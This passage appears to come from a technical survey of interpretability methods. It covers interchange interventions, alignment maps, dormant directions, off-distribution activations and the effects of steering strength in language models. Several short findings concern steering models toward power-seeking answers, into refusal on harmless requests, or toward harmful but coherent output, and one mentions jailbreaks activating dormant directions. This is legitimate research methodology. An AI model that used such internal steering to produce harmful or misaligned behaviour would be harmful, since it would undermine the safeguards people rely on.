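The spike is zero at every whole number, so r and r′ give identical results in all eleven tests. At strength 2.5 they differ by B, which can be arbitrarily large. More tests would rule out this spike but not a narrower one elsewhere.

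A limit on smoothness closes the gap. If the error can change by at most K per unit of strength, then

$$e(z) \le \max_j e(z_j) + K d$$

where the z_j are the tested strengths and d is the fill distance, the largest distance from any point of the region to the nearest tested point. In this example d is 0.5. If the output is a gift in dollars, the largest tested error is 2 dollars and K is 4 dollars per unit, the error is at most 4 dollars anywhere between −5 and 5.

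K is hard to justify. Estimating it from the same eleven tests doesn't help, because the spike doesn't affect their results. A limit calculated from the network's weights is valid but often far too loose to be useful. For prompts, even the notion of distance is doubtful, since adding the word "not" changes very little text but can reverse the answer.

Testing every intervention strength, where feasible, removes the need to assume that untested strengths behave like tested ones. A strength stored as a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so a researcher could try them all on one prompt, but two such strengths can have more than four billion combinations.

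A regional claim is often the most useful compromise. In the Dictator Game, "giving rises with steering strength" is false over the range from −5 to 5, but it fits the results between −2 and 3. The smoothness assumption then has to hold only within that narrower range, which excludes the reversal. Users must be able to check whether a case falls in the region before they intervene. For example, the region could be "strengths from −2 to 3, on prompts about dividing money." Defining it as "prompts on which steering works" would make the claim true by definition.

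### The same explanation at two swap rates

Asiaee's experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, shows how much an average claim can depend on the intervention distribution. The network has two hidden layers of 512 units each and classifies more than 98% of test images correctly. The "explanation" is a smaller network that keeps only some of the units in the second hidden layer. One method, variance-based pruning, removes the units whose activations vary least across the training images. A second merges units using learned weighted sums, and a third removes units at random.

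A test uses two images, a base and a source. Each kept unit independently takes its value from the source image with probability p, and otherwise from the base image. Asiaee makes the same swaps in the full network and in the smaller one. The score is the share of tests in which both networks output the same digit.

| Method | Units kept | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
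| Merging | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Random | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| Merging | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| Variance-based | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| Merging | 64 | 0.929 | 0.462 |
| Variance-based | 64 | 0.633 | 0.364 |

With 256 units kept, p = 0.1 swaps about 26 of them and p = 0.5 swaps about 128. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the variance-based abstraction's score from 0.990 to 0.689, with nothing else changed. The likely reason is that a small swap usually doesn't change either network's answer. As p approaches 0, the test becomes a comparison on ordinary images, which a well-pruned network passes easily. At p = 0.5, about half of the kept units have their values from the base image and half from another image. The full network also has 256 units that the smaller network lacks, and these still have their values from the base image.

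Comparisons between methods also depend on p. With 128 units, merging beats variance-based pruning by 0.039 at p = 0.1 and trails it by 0.010 at p = 0.5, which is well within the margin of error. A researcher who ran only the harsher test, at p = 0.5, would see no clear difference between them.

The pruned network's fidelity depends on the swap rate, so 0.990 and 0.689 each apply only to the rate at which they were measured. A study that mixed the two rates equally would report about 0.84, which is not the fidelity at either rate. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong, with confidence intervals. This is sound advice, but anyone who wants to use the result still has to decide which distribution resembles the intended use.

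The measure of disagreement also matters, though less. In a separate comparison, Asiaee scored the same tests by whether the predicted digits matched, by KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) and by L₂, a squared-distance measure. For values of p up to 0.2, all scores lay between 0.94 and 0.99, too close to tell apart. At p = 0.5, matching digits gave 0.674 and KL divergence gave 0.578, a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty. If two networks both choose "7" but one is nearly certain and the other much less so, matching digits counts this as full agreement, while KL divergence registers the difference. Testing only mild interventions can therefore hide the effect of the choice of score.

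### When the alignment map does the work

So far the translation between network and explanation has been fixed in advance. In distributed alignment search it is learned, as a rotation of the activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if this alignment map can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an interchange abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

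- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues show that this is almost certain for randomly initialised transformers, the usual architecture of language models, if one ignores rounding.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
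- The network solves the task.

In outline, an activation that is unique to its input identifies that input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable and place it in the block of coordinates under test. After the swap, the inverse map can produce an activation that makes the remaining layers give the predicted output. The map has then done the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Testing a larger sample of swaps doesn't reveal this, because the network's output matches the prediction for every swap in the population.

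The conditions are plausible but not guaranteed, because some networks cannot produce every output and a layer can merge inputs that differed earlier. The theorem also proves only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps with reversible neural networks. On indirect object identification, they tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks the answer. With a flexible map, it reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia language models, which cannot do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map gave near-perfect scores only once training was complete.

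Flexible maps can also remove evidence about where a variable is. On the equal-pairs task, linear maps gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first two, which suggests that the relevant variables are easier to manipulate in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared. But for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map having too little capacity.

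One reply is that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, and Sutter and colleagues partly accept this. When they used different names for training and testing, the learned map had low IIA. But untrained models also scored highly on held-out examples, so holding out random examples is too weak a check. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that a memorised map cannot handle.

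Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but dispute what it implies. They regard any successful alignment, however contorted, as showing that a network implements an algorithm in a genuine but minimal sense, because the alignment gives control over the network's output. They add that a good explanation must also predict behaviour in new cases. For example, if a child judges whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation by first comparing the pictures within each pair, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the pictures. An alignment that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions. This answer seems right for most uses of interpretability, but it relies on the choice of new cases, rather than the definition of implementation, to rule out contorted alignments.

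Another response is to restrict the map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation so that only linear maps that never lengthen a vector are allowed. Linear maps have some support, since their scores followed the Pythia model's own learning more closely than those of non-linear maps. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. A linear restriction would also miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly.

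*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows that, once the blocks of coordinates are fixed, any invertible change within each block, followed by a reordering of coordinates, preserves every abstraction built on those blocks. Any other invertible change breaks at least one. For example, suppose two bits each hold one variable, and a map replaces the first bit with 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The map loses no information, but setting the first variable to 0 now means copying the second coordinate into the first, so the intervention depends on the other variable instead of inserting a constant. The theorem limits the damage that a flexible map can do to a correct set of blocks, but it doesn't provide a way to find the correct blocks.

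The claim should state the permitted class of alignment maps, along with the inputs and interventions. For indirect object identification, a researcher might claim that a rotation at a specified layer, fitted on one set of names, predicts the model's answer in at least 95% of swaps between prompts that use other names. Repeating the search for a rotation on an untrained copy of the model is a useful control that takes little extra work. If the score is just as high there, it probably comes from the alignment map rather than from anything the model learned.

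## Choosing the variables and the limits of their values

The language model Llama-2-13B has an activation with 5,120 coordinates at each layer and token position. Testing just two values of each coordinate in every combination would take 2⁵¹²⁰ runs. A researcher can therefore vary only a few directions, and the study's causal claim covers only those directions, over the ranges the researcher sets.

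### Turning a graded property into a direction

Zhou and colleagues devised a procedure for properties that come in degrees and applied it to verb bias. They edited steering vectors, each of which was the average activation at the verb over ten prompts whose sentences had the same verb and structure, as in either "gave a book to her" or "gave her a book". They made 50 vectors for each of 22 verbs in each structure, 2,200 in all.

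They began with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept 50 components and standardized each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The method could work without PCA, but the 2,200 vectors had only 22 distinct bias values, so a regression on all 5,120 coordinates could easily have fitted chance patterns in the sample.

Next they fitted a regression that predicts the bias from the components:

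$$g(\hat{y}) = \beta_0 + \beta^{\top}\tilde{z}$$

Here z̃ holds the scaled components, ŷ is the predicted bias, and g stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. To move the prediction to a target y\*, an edit has to change the right-hand side by g(y\*) − g(ŷ). Many edits would do this, and the shortest one runs parallel to the regression coefficients:

$$\Delta\tilde{z} = \frac{g(y^*) - g(\hat{y})}{\lVert\beta_S\rVert^2}\,\beta_S$$

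S is the set of components that the edit may change. Zhou and colleagues used the five with the largest coefficients and report that using one or all 50 instead made no significant difference. They then reversed the scaling and the PCA to turn the result back into an ordinary steering vector.

Suppose two components have coefficients 2 and 1, the predicted bias is 0.3 and the target is 0.7. If g is the logit, ln(y/(1 − y)), the predicted logit has to rise by 1.69. Dividing this by 2² + 1² = 5 and multiplying by each coefficient gives an increase of 0.68 for the first component and 0.34 for the second.

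The reversed slope for flipped biases and the nearly flat slopes for extreme ones appeared in Llama models with 1, 8 and 13 billion parameters.

Zhou and colleagues also checked that the regression had not just memorised the verbs, by fitting it on 21 verbs and predicting the bias of the one left out. The rank correlation between predicted and true bias reached about 0.8 around layer 10. At layer 5 the correlation was still weak, so a direction from that layer may partly reflect individual verbs, even though edits there already shifted the output.

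Three new targets per verb are too few to show the shape of the response. Setting every verb to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would take 110 verb-target pairs and show whether the response is straight, bent or stepped. Targets very close to 0 or 1 can push a vector far beyond any in the sample. The logit of 1, for example, is infinite, so an edit has to stop short of it, and the logit doubles from 4.6 at 0.99 to 9.2 at 0.9999.

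As the formula is written, reversing the PCA in the final step also discards whatever part of the vector lies outside the 50 components. The fair control is a vector that goes through the same conversion without the edit.

Even a successful edit doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on the variable. Zhou and colleagues also edited an "error signal", which measures how far a sentence's structure departs from what its verb favours. From layer 15 onward, these edits changed the output in the way that a theory of learning from surprise predicts. Yet adding the unedited vectors did not produce the larger effect that the theory predicts for surprising sentences.

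### Curved paths

A straight direction suits a property whose activations lie roughly along a line, but the activations for the days of the week form a loop. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer, reduced them to 64 components, and fitted a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. The variable is the position along this curve, and they tested 50 positions on each path between two days.

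If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would lie 22% of the radius from the centre, far from any of the days. In the experiments, straight paths made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, while paths along the curve moved it through the days in order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar result for a model predicting numbers from a distribution. Steering in a straight line pushed the predictions far from the intended distribution, and steering along a fitted spline kept them closer.

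A spline of this kind requires a known series of values to pass through. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, need only two classes of examples. They use kernel PCA, which in effect runs PCA on products of coordinates as well as on the coordinates themselves. It compares two activations a and a′ by

$$k(a, a') = (a \cdot a' + \gamma)^p$$

with p equal to 2 or 3 and γ a constant. A straight step in the new space corresponds to a curved one in the original space. The method maps an activation into the new space, steps along the difference between the two class means, maps the result back approximately, and restores the part of the activation that the mapping lost.

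On multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, Curveball steering changed two small models' answers more than straight steering did in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. On traits in open-ended writing, Curveball steering did better in three comparisons, did worse in four and tied in one. It raised the same Llama model's rudeness score by 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for straight steering.

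Raval and colleagues argue that activation space is curved, citing differences between distances along a learned surface and straight-line distances in a compressed version of the space. Variation in the ratio of these distances across pairs of points is better evidence of curvature than the size of the ratio, since a flat surface that the compression shrank fivefold would give a ratio of 5 everywhere. A curve is worth the extra work when the observed activations clearly bend, as they do for weekdays. Otherwise, a straight direction is preferable because it is easier to define and to bound.

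### Dormant directions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses a direction by its effect on the output, so it can pick one that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains that such a direction can be the sum of a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant direction, which can affect the output but barely varies with the input. Patching along the sum uses the variation in the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one.

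Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the sum of the first two directions gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5 (2 × 2 + 1). The two patches are equally good judged by output alone, but the latter works by changing the second unit, which is 0 on every input.

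Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden units of an MLP, a block that transforms each position's activation separately, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one, so 100% means the two names tie on average. They also removed each direction's null-space component, which the relevant weights map to zero.

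| Layer 8 location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Without null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model keep the correct name, but patching one direction inside it moved the model almost halfway to a tie. Removing the direction's null-space part, which has no effect by itself, eliminated most of that shift. The same removal only slightly reduced the effect of the residual-stream direction, which other experiments also supported.

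Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that there is no reason to expect natural activations to avoid null spaces, so a good direction can fail the same test. In the three-unit network, everyone accepts that the third unit's direction carries x, but when Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed its null-space part, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8. They also point out that the MLP direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

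The reply weakens the null-space test, but it doesn't explain why one direction had a large effect when the whole activation had none in the intended direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how this happens. For small changes, the effect of patching along a direction d of length 1 is

$$e(d) = (d \cdot \Delta)(d \cdot w)$$

where Δ is the source activation minus the base activation and w is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything, so one direction can exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), patching the whole activation does nothing. The diagonal between them has an effect of (1/√2)(1/√2) = 0.5, which is the dormant case.

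Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how DAS is usually trained, since its standard loss keeps falling as the effect grows. In Qwen2.5-0.5B on a sentiment task, a direction learned just before the output had three times the effect of the whole activation. Training directions to match the whole activation's effect removed most of the excess across fourteen models. A simple precaution is to patch the whole activation at the same place and report both effects. An excess doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, because the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also exceeds the whole activation's, by 17 points.

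### How ordinary edits leave the natural region

The patched activation (3, 2, 1) is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike any activation the network produces on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that even the simplest patch can create such an activation.

Suppose the natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the source is at (r, 0) and the base at (0, r), so both are on the edge. Copying the first coordinate of the source into the base gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

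$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

Each coordinate of the patched activation has a natural value, but the activation lies 41% farther out than any natural one. A patch that combined d coordinates from d different inputs could reach a distance of r√d.

Grant and colleagues also prove that the only convex regions that avoid this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. If every swap must stay inside the region, the region must contain every combination of permitted coordinate values, which makes it a box. Rotating the axes, as DAS does, avoids the problem only if the natural region is a box in the new axes.

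To see how often this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One added the difference between two average activations, and another replaced activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of features. The third was a version of DAS. They measured the shift with the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the edited activations were farther from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. The autoencoder's reconstruction alone caused this shift, even though nobody was trying to change a property.

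### Which departures matter

A result can still be valid when an intervention moves an activation outside the natural region. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. In the three-unit network, the patched activation (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural activation (5, 0, 5) only in the first unit, which has no effect on the output. A departure can also be harmless when later layers depend only on whether a coordinate is positive or negative and the edit doesn't change its sign.

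A pernicious departure changes the output through a pathway that is inactive for natural activations. Grant and colleagues build a network with two natural activations for class A and two for class B, where a positive score means A. Adding the difference between the class averages to one of the B activations raises its score from 0 to 0.5, which looks like a successful change from B to A. But the entire score comes from a hidden unit that is 0 for all four natural activations. When they move the edited activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations, the score returns to 0.

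The same edit can also have an effect only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a signal from elsewhere in the input can trigger a third class, C. After the edit, the network outputs C once the signal exceeds 0.75, but with natural activations the signal has to exceed 1.25. Testing only weak signals would not reveal the change.

A departure can undermine some claims but not others. The activation (3, 2, 1) gives the correct output, so it doesn't undermine the claim that patching this direction can set the output to 5, but it does undermine the claim that the network normally carries x in that direction.

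Grant and colleagues suggest a way to check whether an edited activation's departure from natural activations is harmless. The researcher finds the natural activations nearest to the edited one, uses PCA to fit a flat surface through them, and computes the difference between the edited activation and that surface. The researcher then adds this difference to many natural activations and checks whether the network's outputs change. If they never do, the departure is probably harmless, although it could still have an effect in a context outside the test set.

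They also change how DAS is trained. For each swap, they collect natural activations in which the explanation's variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average them into a reference vector. An extra penalty then pulls the edited activation â towards the reference a_ref:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{a} - a_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{a}, a_{\text{ref}})$$

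In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding this penalty with a small weight reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On an artificial ten-class task, replacing the usual DAS loss with a penalty on only the causal directions reduced the earth mover's distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was 0.999, compared with 0.997 under the usual loss. Across 30 training runs, those that stayed closer to natural activations generally had higher IIA on classes outside their training data (R² = 0.73).

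These results support the penalty as a precaution, but most of them come from artificial data. Averages can also be poor references. In the small network above, the average of the two natural A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its score is 0, so the network doesn't classify it as A. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller departure doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

### Why a box tests mostly unnatural points

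Experimenters often set a minimum and a maximum for each variable and spread their tests evenly between them. The combinations form a box. If the natural activations instead form a ball that just touches each side of the box, the ball fills this share of it:

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2 + 1)}$$

where d is the number of variables and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Shrinking the box until it fits inside the ball makes every test natural, but leaves most of the ball untested.

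| Variables | Share of the outer box that the ball fills | Share of the ball that the largest inner box covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 64% |
| 5 | 16% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.4% |

With ten variables, about 2 or 3 of every 1,000 tests in the outer box would land inside the ball. The rest would mostly use activations that the network never produces, so an average over the whole box would almost entirely reflect how the network handles those activations.

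Real activations don't form perfect balls, but scaling the principal components makes a roughly oval cloud rounder, so the figures are a reasonable guide for such clouds. When the activations form a thin loop, as those for the weekdays do, even a two-dimensional box is mostly empty. The calculation is a strong reason to vary only two or three directions at a time, and to define the region by something other than a separate range for each direction.

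### Ways to bound the region

The safest way to choose values is to run the network on many inputs, save the activations, and insert only values from that collection. Each value then occurs naturally at its location, but it may not occur naturally in combination with the base input's activations at other positions, which stay unchanged. Saved activations also cluster around common values and preserve correlations between features of the inputs. If the formal prompts in the collection are also long, a researcher can't use their activations to separate the effect of formality from that of length.

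A density limit allows new values as long as they lie near observed ones. For a roughly oval cloud, a simple version uses the scaled principal components:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \tilde{z}_j^{\,2} \le c$$

where c is the value that, say, 95% of observed activations stay below. This rule excludes the corners of the box but not the empty centre of a loop. The set of all weighted averages of natural activations, their convex hull, has the same defect. For curved regions, the distance to the nearest observed activations is a better measure. Distance from a flat surface fitted through those neighbours is a useful addition but can't replace it, because a point can lie exactly on the surface and still be far from all of them. None of these limits, if computed only on the chosen components, can detect a departure in the thousands of coordinates left out.

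Keeping the activation's length (its norm) fixed is easy, but it is a much weaker constraint. It prevents steering from making the activation unusually large, but most points of a given length are as unnatural as the ones it rules out. It also changes more than the chosen variable. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 0.5 to an activation of length 1 gives a length of 1.12, and scaling this back to 1 shrinks every component of the original activation by 11%.

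In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) learned the shape of the natural region from data. They trained a diffusion model, the kind that generates images by removing noise, on one billion activations from a language model. To correct a steered activation, they add noise to it and have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps, which moves the activation towards the natural region. In Llama 8B models, this made the text more fluent at the same strength of steering effect.

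The correction is promising for steering, where the goal is fluent text. In an experiment, however, removing the noise may also move the activation along the direction under test, so an edit meant to have strength 3 might end up at 2.4. The researcher should measure the coordinate again after the correction and use the new value in the analysis.

A sensible starting point for most studies is a density limit on two or three components and a check on the full activation's distance from its nearest neighbours. Together they permit values between the observed ones, which are necessary for a claim about a continuous variable, and the researcher can apply both before running the network.

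### When to test outside the region

Claims about steering often have to cover off-distribution activations, because steering produces them. Luo and colleagues found that a steering vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation it is added to. If the two are perpendicular and equally long, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original activation and is 41% longer. Someone who plans to use that vector needs to know how the network behaves at the resulting activation, even if ordinary inputs never produce one like it.

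Deliberately pushing activations outside their natural range can also test the claim that a direction has no effect on the network. Natural activations may vary too little along that direction to show this clearly, so pushing them further along it is a fair test. Grant and colleagues accept this use, and note that some patching methods create unnatural activations on purpose to test whether a proposed circuit is complete.

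Safety research has another reason to test values outside the range that ordinary prompts produce. A new jailbreak could activate a direction that is dormant on those prompts. If intervening on the direction changes whether the model refuses, that is a useful warning, although it doesn't show that any prompt can activate the direction.

Even many results from outside the region are weak evidence for a claim about how the network computes its ordinary answers. A researcher who wants to make both kinds of claim should set the boundary before testing, mark each test as inside or outside it, and calculate the results for each group separately. In the ten-variable box, 99.75% of tests fall outside the ball, so the pooled results could look good even if every test inside the ball failed.

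## How outputs change with the strength of an intervention

After picking a direction and the minimum and maximum strength, a researcher has to decide which strengths between them to test. Three strengths are enough if the output changes linearly with strength. If the output stays flat and then jumps, three evenly spaced strengths show only which half of the range contains the jump. If it rises and then falls back, they can miss the effect. Language models show all three patterns.

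### Flat stretches and sharp jumps

An early study of jumps, by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They saved each prompt's activation after the first layer, at the last token, and then ran the first prompt with a blend of the two:

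$$a(t) = A + t\,(B - A)$$

A and B are the two saved activations, and t took 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The output measure was how far the model's final activation had moved at each value, as a share of the distance at t = 1. With dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed near t = 0 and t = 1 but changed sharply in between. With similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the smallest model's output changed almost linearly with t.

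Janiak and colleagues then blended activations from 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. They saw similar shapes in several other model families, but not in Gemma. In one model, blending after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump, so intervention strengths probably need to be spaced most closely in early layers.

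They also recorded the steepest slope for each pair separately, which is good practice. If the output jumps for every prompt, but at points spread evenly between t = 0.3 and t = 0.7, the mean over prompts changes steadily across that range even though the output for each prompt changes abruptly.

More recently, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these jumps occur at boundaries between regions that the model's layers actively keep separate. The researchers passed circles of equally long activations through several layers and measured how fast the output changed with the angle. Two natural activations usually had a barrier between them, a range of angles where the output changed quickly. Artificial activations with similar statistics mostly had no such barrier, so a response curve measured between them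 can look smoother than one measured between natural activations.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers fell into different basins, and pushing a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. Finlayson and colleagues also steered a model from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each activation so that it landed in the Chinese basin. The model produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than with a fixed strength, presumably because a fixed strength is too weak to reach the basin on some inputs.

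### One direction or a mixture

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where the flat stretch, or plateau, ends. They rotated an activation a towards a chosen direction without changing its length:

$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\,\lVert a\rVert\, u$$

where u is the part of the direction perpendicular to a, scaled to length 1. They did this at layer 2 and recorded how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this movement passes a threshold.

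They then rotated towards mixtures of two directions, u = cos φ u₁ + sin φ u₂. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles at which each direction breaks the plateau alone, the angles for mixtures closely fit the curve

$$\left(\frac{\sin\theta\cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{\sin\theta\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\right)^{p} = 1$$

The exponent p describes how pushes along the two directions combine. At p = 2, only the total size of the push matters, after each direction is rescaled by its own threshold. When p is above 2, the model is more sensitive to a push along either direction alone than to a mixture of the two.

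In Gemma-2-9B, the mean p was 2.42 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". It was 2.28 for directions from a sparse autoencoder and 2.21 for directions optimised to change later activations as much as possible. For principal components, random directions and averaged differences between random activations, it was between 2.03 and 2.05. The result for contrasting prompts held in five other models, and p fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated those directions towards random ones.

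Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim read this as a sign that the model corrects small errors while staying sensitive to meaningful features, though they allow that the plateaus could reflect some other kind of learned robustness. Either explanation has the same consequences for testing. If two directions are equally sensitive and p = 2.4, an even mixture of them has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a push along one direction, or 6% larger, to take the model off the plateau. Each part of that mixture is only $2^{-1/p}$, or 75%, of the push that direction would need alone. Testing each direction separately at 75% would therefore show almost no effect, although pushing along both at that strength takes the model off the plateau.

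Most of that combined effect would also occur at p = 2, where each part would be 71%. The exponent is more useful for understanding the model than for planning tests, but any claim about two directions at once still requires testing mixtures. The directions also differed in sensitivity, by up to about 70-fold on one output measure, so one list of strengths won't suit them all.

### Responses that rise and then fall

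Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirate and vegan personas, and punctuation habits. They used coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. Trait expression usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily to almost nothing. A minority of behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, did better under stronger steering.

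The best strength also depended on how the vector was built. For the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at low strengths, while vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher strengths. Anyone who rebuilds a vector from new data should therefore test a range of strengths again instead of reusing the old best value.

A trait score can fall because the model has stopped expressing the trait or because it has stopped writing coherent text. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B on 313 harmful requests and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one counted as harmful. Only 63 answers were coherent at strength 3, and only 4 at strength 5. The harmful count is close to zero at strength 1 because the steering is too weak, and at strength 5 because almost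 all the answers are incoherent.

### A theory of steering strength

The rise and fall that Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for individual tokens has a different cause and can happen while the text is still fluent. In their simplified model, each context has a vector h, and a single matrix W turns h into a score for every token. They assume that the vocabulary divides into separate concepts, that each context contains tokens from only one concept, and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

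Since the scores are linear in h, adding αv raises the score of token z by αM(z), apart from a constant that all tokens share. M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the contexts that express the target concept, minus its average in the contexts used for contrast. The steered probability is then

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \overline{M}_\alpha$$

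where $\overline{M}_\alpha$ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its M is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, which raises the average until it overtakes every token except those with the very highest M.

Suppose a model can choose among three words and the vector steers towards joy:

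| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| "glad" | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| "joyful" | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Both joy words | – | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The probability of the whole concept triples between steering strengths 0 and 2, but the probability of "glad" is almost the same at both, so a researcher who measured only "glad" at those strengths would conclude that steering does almost nothing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's probability keeps rising with strength, along an S-shaped curve whose position depends on the context. The shape of a response therefore depends on the output measure as well as on the network.

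They also prove that near α = 0 the model's prediction loss on its training data grows with the square of α, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase in loss. For very large strengths, they analyse a real transformer, which rescales its activations at every layer. The added vector then dominates the activations, and the output approaches a limit that depends on v but not on the prompt. Tests near that limit therefore show only how the vector affects the output layer, not how the network handles a particular input.

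In experiments on eleven language models, the probabilities of most plotted tokens rose and fell as predicted, the loss was U-shaped around zero intervention strength, and the share of answers expressing the concept mostly followed an S-curve. The exceptions arose when punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. This may also explain many of the falling trait scores that Bas and Novak recorded.

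The theory's assumptions limit what it can predict. Real prompts mix concepts, and the simplified model has no layers after the point of steering, so it can't produce plateaus like those Janiak and colleagues found. The theory gives good reason to expect peaks and saturation, but finding the strengths at which they occur still requires a sweep.

### What a single strength can hide

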